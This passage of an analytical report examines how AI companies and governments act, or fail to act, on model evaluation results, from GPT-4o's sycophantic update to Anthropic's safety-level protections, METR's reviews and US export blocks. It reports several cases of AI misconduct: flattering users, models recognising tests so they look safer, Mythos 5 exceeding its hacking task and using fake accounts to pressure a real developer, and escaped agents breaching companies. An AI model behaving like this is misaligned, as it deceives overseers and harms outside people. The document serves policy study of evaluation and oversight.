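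In their own experiment, from November 2025, Spohn and colleagues showed 1,713 American local officials pairs of imaginary evaluations in which 15 facts varied at random, and asked which programme, if either, they would recommend. Only 2.5% of the officials were elected politicians, so the results mainly concern the employees who run local programmes. The table shows how much some of the 15 facts changed the chance of a recommendation.

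| Comparison | Change in chance of recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 points |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | 5.4 points |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 points (could be due to chance) |

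Officials gave a large effect the same weight whether it came from a randomised experiment or a focus group. They also trusted an evaluation more when it reported a large effect, even if nothing else about it had changed. This is a serious mistake, because a study of 20 people can easily show a large effect by chance. Officials were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they saw the percentage change rather than the change in percentage points. For example, a fall in evictions from 6% to 4.5% can be described as a fall of 25% or of 1.5 percentage points.

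Officials' interest in politics and feasibility is easier to defend, because a programme can't help anyone if the council blocks it. Researchers rarely supply this information. Spohn and colleagues used an AI model to classify 15,995 research documents and found that 88% described the evaluation method, about 30% gave the cost, and fewer than 12% mentioned the political context.

The survey results differ greatly from the record of the 30 cities, probably because only 0.7% of the emailed officials took part and recommending something in a survey doesn't commit anyone to any work. The size of the effect mattered most in the survey but had no clear influence in the cities. A fit with existing processes added about 5 points in the survey, while having an existing letter to change added 55 points in the cities.

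## AI companies and the evaluations of their own models

The 30 American cities rarely kept using a new letter after its trial, because someone had to decide to keep sending it. AI companies face a similar gap between a test result and a decision about a model. They can narrow it with a safety framework that sets out in advance what they will do if a result is worrying. Between April 2025 and November 2026, three companies explained enough about four of their releases for outsiders to see what difference such a rule makes.

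### From a test result to a release

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2025, a result led to a release decision in five steps:

1. Anthropic defines a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger protections. One threshold is the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people with basic scientific training.
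2. Nobody can safely test that ability directly, so staff and outside specialists use substitutes. They set the model related tasks, such as questions about acquiring a virus, and experts try to get dangerous help from it, which is known as red-teaming.
3. Anthropic compares the results with those of earlier models and judges how close the new model is to the threshold.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, or if Anthropic cannot establish that it is far enough below, the company must use the stronger protections.
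5. Anthropic tests the protections, releases the model and monitors how people use it.

The policy works like a directive decision aid only in the fourth step. Before that, the company chooses the tests and interprets the results, so its leaders can influence the outcome without overriding the rule.

### The GPT-4o update

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company checked updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI ran automated tests of skill and behaviour, had experienced staff try the model, ran safety tests, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had no rule for sycophancy, the problem it faced in April 2025.

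OpenAI's April update did well on the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they complained about its tone rather than about sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its leaders gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague complaint and released the update.

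OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, reinforcing their anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and on Monday the company began to restore the earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In most of the earlier cases, experts trusted their own judgment over better statistics, but OpenAI's leaders wrongly trusted statistics over their experts. An A/B test records what users like, and people often like flattery, so the flattery that the testers had half noticed could raise the score. OpenAI also thinks that the flattery came partly from training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings also record what users like, so the test was poorly suited to catching the problem.

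OpenAI now calls the release "the wrong call". The company did not need to know that the testers were right in order to wait, because a few days spent finding out what bothered them would have done far less harm than giving a flawed model to hundreds of millions of people. One correct warning does not establish how often testers' unease is justified, and with only five major updates in the previous year, OpenAI had few past cases to check. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the A/B tests look good.

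### Stronger protections for Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic got an unwelcome result that was covered by one of its rules. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks related to biological and other weapons. Some outside red-teamers said it behaved differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, improved only modestly and stayed well below the threshold.

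Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and thought that its ordinary protections might be enough. It applied the stronger ones because it could not rule out the need for them. The rule required the company to show that the stronger protections were unnecessary. If it had required proof of danger instead, the same uncertain result would have left the ordinary protections in place.

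The new protections included separate AI models, called classifiers, that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons. They add to the cost of running the model and sometimes block legitimate requests. Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. It had begun preparing these measures before it knew how Opus 4 would perform, because the previous model's scores had suggested that the threshold was near. It could therefore act on the result with little extra work, like a city that already had a letter in use.

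Anthropic still released Opus 4, so the case is evidence that leaders will accept an unwelcome result when doing so requires a moderate sacrifice, but weaker evidence that they would cancel a release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since cited a delay to Claude Mythos, a later and more capable model, as a larger sacrifice for safety.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

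Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights. Once others have copied a model's weights, Moonshot cannot block dangerous requests to those copies or recall the model the way OpenAI recalled its update. Its main chance to act on an evaluation result is therefore before it publishes the weights.

In October 2026 Moonshot reported that further training had made its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, steadily better at exploiting security flaws, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two stages of training, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the result with a version trained on everything. Each model received a short hint and the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, and had to take control of the program with its defences switched on. The version trained on everything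 succeeded in 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the filtered version, which was the one meant for release, succeeded in 81.0%.

The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

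Moonshot says its open models should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That limit rises whenever a rival releases a stronger model. Using this limit also means treating open and closed models as equally dangerous at the same level of skill, although the owner of a closed model can ban a user or add a filter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has warned that open models with growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

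The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This may be true, but it equally supports releasing the version that scored 90.5%, so it does not explain why 81% was low enough. Outsiders have been able to test the released model since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the version the company kept.

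### One model released as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic can restrict what its customers do with a model, which gives it choices that Moonshot lacks. On 9 November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic had already released the previous generation in two forms, and the protections for Opus 4 had included exemptions for vetted customers.

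A split release lets a company act on evidence that its model is dangerous without giving up most of its sales, but researchers with a legitimate use for the blocked abilities have to apply for access. The safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model, so they don't address harm that the model might do without being asked.

The table compares the four decisions. In the last column, "no" means the company did not publicly dismiss the result as irrelevant to its model.

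| Release | Rule before the result | Was the result welcome? | Who bore the cost? | Did leaders say it did not apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | None for sycophancy | The scores were, the testers' doubts were not | Users, until the company withdrew it | No, but they gave the doubts too little weight |
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes, with a stated threshold | No | Anthropic, and users with wrongly blocked requests | No, they acted before they were sure that it applied |
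| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A principle, stated at the launch | No | Moonshot gave up some ability; potential victims of hacking bear the remaining risk | No, but they argued that rivals' models were stronger |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Yes, a framework and an earlier split release | Mixed, since the same skills are useful and dangerous | Researchers who must apply for access | No, they gave the two versions different safeguards |

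Four cases are too few to establish that rules cause better decisions. Companies also chose which cases to describe, so a worrying result that a company shelved without telling anyone would not appear in the table. Still, no rule covered the problem in the release that went worst, and Anthropic adopted the most costly safeguards under a rule it had written before it saw the result.

### Companies that rewrite their own rules

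A company can also avoid the consequences of a result by changing its framework. If it rewrites a rule before it would have to break it, outsiders see no override. On the day of the Opus 4 release, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* argued that Anthropic had already loosened earlier promises, and pointed out that such frameworks were voluntary in the United States.

The largest loosening came with the third version of Anthropic's policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this version abandons the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also criticises a second, weaker document, the frontier compliance framework, because it does not bind the company's internal use of models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the exchange that followed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei defended both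 changes as necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made anyway, including strict biological safeguards after worrying results in trials of whether its models help people make weapons.

There is a case for flexibility, because companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, and a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But a promise to stop matters most when a result is bad and stopping is expensive, which is also when leaders will most want flexibility. Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic often makes sacrifices for safety, but outsiders cannot predict from them what it will do next time, as they could from a fixed rule.

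Other changes are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) announced new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such revisions may be improvements, but they make successive reports harder to compare. Companies have also acted without a threshold. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. Those incidents seem to have prompted leaders to act when years of warnings about the same danger had not.

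### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A framework is only self-assessment unless someone outside the company checks its reasoning. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In May 2026 it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because other evidence had appeared since, including METR's own tests.

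The August report raised its rating of a different risk, misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic had said. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause such harm, and put less trust in Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards.

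They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reasons for agreeing that a model is safe matter more here than the agreement itself. If a model is misaligned, or nobody can tell whether it is, and it is safe only because it is known to be weak, each more capable successor is less safe. METR already had trouble measuring how capable the models were. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability from the results. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks, but it based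 this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But because of the veto, readers cannot be sure that a harsher review would have appeared.

METR had much wider access for its next review, in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. In 2025, Anthropic had strengthened the protections on Opus 4 simply because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. The two thresholds are different, but the disagreement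 illustrates how much depends on who decides whether a model has crossed one.

Readers cannot settle that disagreement for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. This is a legitimate commercial reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. But readers have to trust METR's judgment, as a court has to trust a psychiatrist who cannot show how she reached her opinion.

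### Models that recognise tests

Company leaders are sometimes right to give an evaluation result little weight. One reason is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises eight tests out of ten, it will misbehave in only 2% of tests. So if an earlier model misbehaved in 10% of tests and a later one does in 2%, the later model may misbehave a fifth as often in real tasks, or it may only be better at recognising tests.

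This became a practical dispute after AISI tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's internet connection on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

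Training can also produce falsely reassuring test results, even when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Cotra warns that companies may have taught their models to do well on the published tests of alignment. An inspector faces much the same problem with surgical teams that have learned to tick every box on a checklist.

A model's ability to recognize tests is mostly a reason to distrust good results. A model that misbehaves when it might suspect it is being watched is unlikely to behave better when nobody is watching. The main exception is a model that causes real damage because it thinks its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic came close to making this kind of argument in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. According to Calvin, the company blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter.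 Amodei has accepted that the company could have handled this better.

Faulty test conditions can give a model the opportunity to do harm, but they don't fully explain why the model takes it. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 had internet access and took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Leaders who want to dismiss those nine runs would need to know what made them different from the other 34.

### From one test to one deployment

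Leaders can also object that their model is new, so the records of earlier models are weak evidence about it. This resembles the claim that group statistics do not apply to an individual. But AI evaluators can run the same model thousands of times and measure how often it misbehaves, which people who assess offenders cannot do.

These evaluations measure a rate under one set of conditions. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 35%. That interval describes Mythos 5 on AISI's hacking challenge, with an internet connection and without the usual safeguards. It does not describe Fable 5, which has the safeguards, when a customer asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. An executive can correctly say that the 21% does not apply to that customer, but she cannot conclude that the customer's risk is negligible, because the test did not measure it. To estimate that risk,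 she needs a test closer to how customers use the product, or records of how the product behaves in use.

Clean test results also transfer poorly to full-scale use. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. Evaluators who run 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers hold a billion conversations a week, it will happen about 1,000 times in that week. A small trial before release, such as OpenAI's A/B test, can therefore show no problems and still be poor evidence about rare harms at full scale.

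Average scores can also mislead by hiding whether a model's errors are predictable. Suppose two models each answer 97% of test questions correctly. One always fails on the same 3%, so a company that identifies those questions can send them to a person. The other has a 3% chance of failing on any question, and the company cannot tell in advance which answers to check. A single run of the test gives both models about the same score, so evaluators have to ask each question many times to tell them apart.

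Unpredictable errors do the most harm when a model has to complete many steps in a row. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and the errors are independent, a 20-step task succeeds only 54% of the time. Leaders who plan to let a model work unsupervised should therefore give less weight to a score of 97%. Other leaders may have good reason to give less weight to the failures. If most of a model's errors come from misreading images, they matter less to a company whose product handles only text than to a hospital that wants a model to read scans.

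## Governments and the results of AI evaluations

A government can force a company to act on a test result it would rather ignore. For most of President Trump's first 15 months back in office, the American government showed little interest in doing so. It was removing the previous administration's AI rules, and companies submitted models for federal testing voluntarily.

A test result changed the US government's approach to new AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, could exploit security flaws in major operating systems and applications by itself. About a month later, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the Commerce Department's standards institute announced that a task force would test new models before release for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed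 to hand over versions with few or no guardrails, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done in 2024. The government did not say what it would do if a model did badly in the tests.

Officials had no procedure for such a result, and the news was bad. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had in effect told Washington he had built a cyber weapon. Sacks said this "got everyone really worried", but conceded that there was some truth in it (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). About 50 organisations were already using the model to find and repair flaws in their software, so officials had more evidence than a score and Anthropic's word.

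### The June executive order

The White House needed two attempts to turn its concern into a procedure. The Next Web reported that Trump cancelled the signing of a draft order on 21 May because he feared it could weaken America's lead in AI. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the draft with the order he signed on 2 June. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and some in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

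The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are above it. Developers may ask the government to check a model, may give the government early access to it, and may help choose which partners get it next. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a compulsory licence.

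The order therefore creates a test with a cut-off, but it does not specify what should happen to a model above it. A company could submit such a model, wait 30 days and release it without going against any recommendation. Outsiders could not tell, because the test is classified. The secrecy has a purpose, since criminals could use a public ranking of hacking ability to choose a model. But it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking whether officials act on the results.

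### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Less than two weeks after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models it had just released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic, which had presented Fable 5 as a safer version of Mythos, complied by taking both models offline for everyone. Officials had reportedly found ways past the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access* (2026) describes the instruction as an export control directive and reports Anthropic's complaint that it received no specific details of the concern.

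If those reports are right, this is the clearest case of officials acting on a test result. They could act within days because export controls already existed, though lawmakers had designed them for other purposes.

Officials acted quickly, but their decision may not have been right. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, said that almost nobody in his field thought the block had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Comparing Fable with other models is the right test because a block protects few people if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But officials may have had evidence that Stamos had not seen. Anthropic was in much the same position as Eric Loomis,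 who could not challenge a risk score because its method was secret.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic considered it the safer model. This could still be a sensible choice, since a powerful model used by a few vetted defenders may do less harm than a weaker one that anyone can use.

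OpenAI announced the same day that, at the administration's request, only about 20 approved customers could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The restriction applied even though OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

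### Incidents and a voluntary accord

During the summer, AI agents that had escaped their developers' control broke into companies' computer systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, notes that the White House finished its testing framework weeks after these breaches. The breaches probably don't explain the timing, because the June order had set a 60-day deadline and the White House announced the framework was ready on 3 August, 62 days after the order.

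Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the framework, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents anyway.

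The incidents more clearly affected what people outside the administration demanded. On 16 September a group of organisations wrote to the Senate, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, to ask for binding safety standards and compulsory, independent evaluations. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

Trump chose a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the heads of several AI companies promised on 29 September to set up internal controls, have an external auditor assess them, and give the auditor's reports to a board committee. Companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Earlier that day he had said that he would never stifle the technology's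 growth. He argued that America was ahead of China and should stay there, which is a reason to accept the risk but doesn't dispute the evidence.

The accord has since become somewhat firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. However, the accord sets no penalty for a company whose auditor finds that its controls do not work.

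The US federal centre that tests AI models has become weaker and less open. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but if the centre does not publish, only officials will know whether its findings changed a decision.

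The same article compares this with car safety. Government researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national standards, so a bad result can have consequences. The AI centre had no standards to enforce and, by November, no public record.

### Britain's institute and its access to models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about eight times the budget of the American centre for testing AI, which would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million a year. AISI's warning about open models with hacking skills and its test of Mythos 5 should worry ministers.

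British ministers have had no formal way to base a decision about a model's release on such a finding. In 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later AISI still depended on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before AISI did. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation as "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

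Britain's testing body, AISI, is well funded and publishes its results, but it has little power over the companies. American officials can take a model offline, but their testing centre is small and no longer publishes. AISI also needs companies' permission, which gives it a reason not to upset them, though its published criticism suggests that this has not silenced it.

### What California and the European Union require

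California's law came closer to being based on evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests and the ability to shut a model down. He objected, among other things, that it did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. He appointed experts to advise him, and in June 2025 they reported, citing AI companies' own test results, that evidence of dangerous abilities had grown since their draft in March. Three months later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53.

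SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It does not let the state block a model because of a bad result, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version with its reasons. This only partly solves the problem of companies rewriting their rules, because a company can still loosen a threshold if it does so publicly, and the fine is small for firms that spend billions of dollars on data centres.

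The European Union wrote its procedure for acting on evaluation results before most of the results were available. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and adopted the Act in 2024. Developers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. From August 2026 the European Commission can enforce these duties with fines and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. The Act sets no score that triggers these measures, so the Commission has to judge whether a result is bad enough to justify them.

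| Case | What officials reacted to | Procedure already in place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements and June order | A company's test of hacking ability | Voluntary testing | More voluntary testing, with a secret threshold |
| US block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officials' reported success in bypassing safeguards | Export controls | Both models offline within days |
| US accord | Incidents involving AI agents | Voluntary testing | Voluntary controls and auditors |
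| AISI's findings in Britain | Test results | None for blocking a release | Published warnings |
| California's SB 53 | An expert report that cited company tests | None | Duties to publish and report |
| EU AI Act | Concern about general-purpose AI | None when lawmakers wrote it | Duties to test, which the Commission can enforce |

All three American cases involved bad news. Good results seldom require a decision, so there is little record of how officials respond to them. The table also suggests that people in power sometimes act without waiting for an incident. American officials acted on test results in the spring and on reported weaknesses in safeguards in June, before the summer's breaches. Their response to the breaches was milder than the June block, perhaps because they had no existing power that suited the problem as well.

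### How much evidence to wait for

Many researchers want AI policy to rest on better evidence and think laws should help produce it. They propose rewarding companies for testing models before release, requiring more public disclosure, collecting reports of harm, and protecting outside researchers who try to break a model's safeguards. They also want evaluators to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine or another model. Stamos's objection to the Fable block was about marginal risk.

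Critics of this approach warn that a demand for more evidence can become an excuse for delay. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation for years. Many supporters of evidence-based policy accept this history, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to do before the evidence arrives. Because companies hold much of the evidence about AI, a government that doesn't require them to disclose it may wait a long time for proof.

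Others fear that governments will act before the evidence justifies it. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* argues that standard tests would be useful but should come from the market. It warns that compulsory government tests would slow American developers and might help established companies shut out open-source competitors. Such tests could indeed favor established companies, since a large company can afford a testing department more easily than a small one. But when companies choose their own tests, they may leave out an important one, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

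The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they may impose useless measures if they act early, and people may be harmed if they wait. The report reviews the science without recommending policies. It notes that in 2025 several companies, including Anthropic with Opus 4, added safeguards against biological weapons without proof that they were needed. It also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so more testing will not always bring more certainty.

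The dilemma is less severe when a measure does little harm and is easy to reverse. Suppose an official judges that releasing a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one by 30 days. By the same calculation as for the cautious emergency doctor, she should delay any model with more than about a 2% chance of being dangerous. She has to estimate that chance by judgment. If she insists on proof of danger instead, her threshold is in effect close to 100%. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence than a short delay because banning a safe model does far more harm.

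The case for waiting also depends on how fast AI is improving, and most people have misjudged that. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

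An official who dismissed company leaders' forecasts as sales talk and trusted the superforecasters would therefore have planned for too little progress. But revenue and mathematics scores do not measure harm, so the leaders' good record on the speed of progress is no reason to accept their assurances or warnings about safety.

### Alarming results without consequences

Repeated warnings can lose their force even if each is accurate. Leicht made this argument in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model and, by his account, no jurisdiction required a model to pass a particular test before release. Companies were publishing worrying results and releasing the models anyway. He thought the results probably showed only where the technology was heading, in which case presenting them dramatically would give sceptics a reason to ignore later, more serious warnings. If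 the results did show serious present danger, he argued, evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop.

He also thinks many results can be read in two opposite ways. Suppose a model deceives its users after evaluators prompt it to pursue a goal no matter what. People who already worry about deception notice that the model is capable of it, while sceptics point out that the evaluators encouraged it. Developers can also benefit from the alarm, because a frightening ability makes a product sound powerful. And some organisations that run evaluations share funders with groups that campaign for governments to require them, which opponents can easily criticise.

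Officials can reasonably learn from false alarms, but a run of harmless releases is weaker evidence against the evaluators than it seems. Suppose evaluators warn about 20 models, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that none of them does is 36%. If no disaster happens, an official who first thought the warnings equally likely to be accurate or worthless should now put the chance that they are worthless at about 74%. She has good reason to trust the evaluators less, but not to ignore their next warning if the possible harm is large.

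The reaction to Mythos Preview suggests that officials were still paying attention to evaluations. Leicht's argument that evaluators should connect their findings to specific harm may still explain why this result drew a response when others had not. Mythos could exploit flaws in software that people were using, which was less open to interpretation than deception in a staged test.

His other main proposal is that somebody should turn each set of results into a recommendation, from no release to unrestricted release, and say whether the concern is about this model or future ones. People could then check later whether the evaluators had been right. Someone other than the evaluators could make the recommendation, since it also involves judgments about costs and benefits. The June order suggests that security officials want evaluators to provide a threshold, an answer within weeks and confidentiality.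 It does not call for a recommendation. The local officials whom Spohn and colleagues surveyed also gave weight to cost and politics, which a hacking score leaves out, though their experiment did not involve AI evaluations.

Members of Congress have begun to propose consequences. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing AI (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). By early December there were three detailed bills, which Hashim and colleagues compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in force.

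- Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would check models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent organisations, and would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with support from both parties, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve.

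MONITOR would turn what the administration did informally in June into a rule that companies could read in advance. Under SAFE, more evaluation results would count, because it covers models that a company uses only internally, which tests before public release would not catch in time. But apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, the same length of time over which most of Todd's forecasters fell behind. Even if Congress passed the bill immediately, companies would not have to meet its standards until mid-2028.
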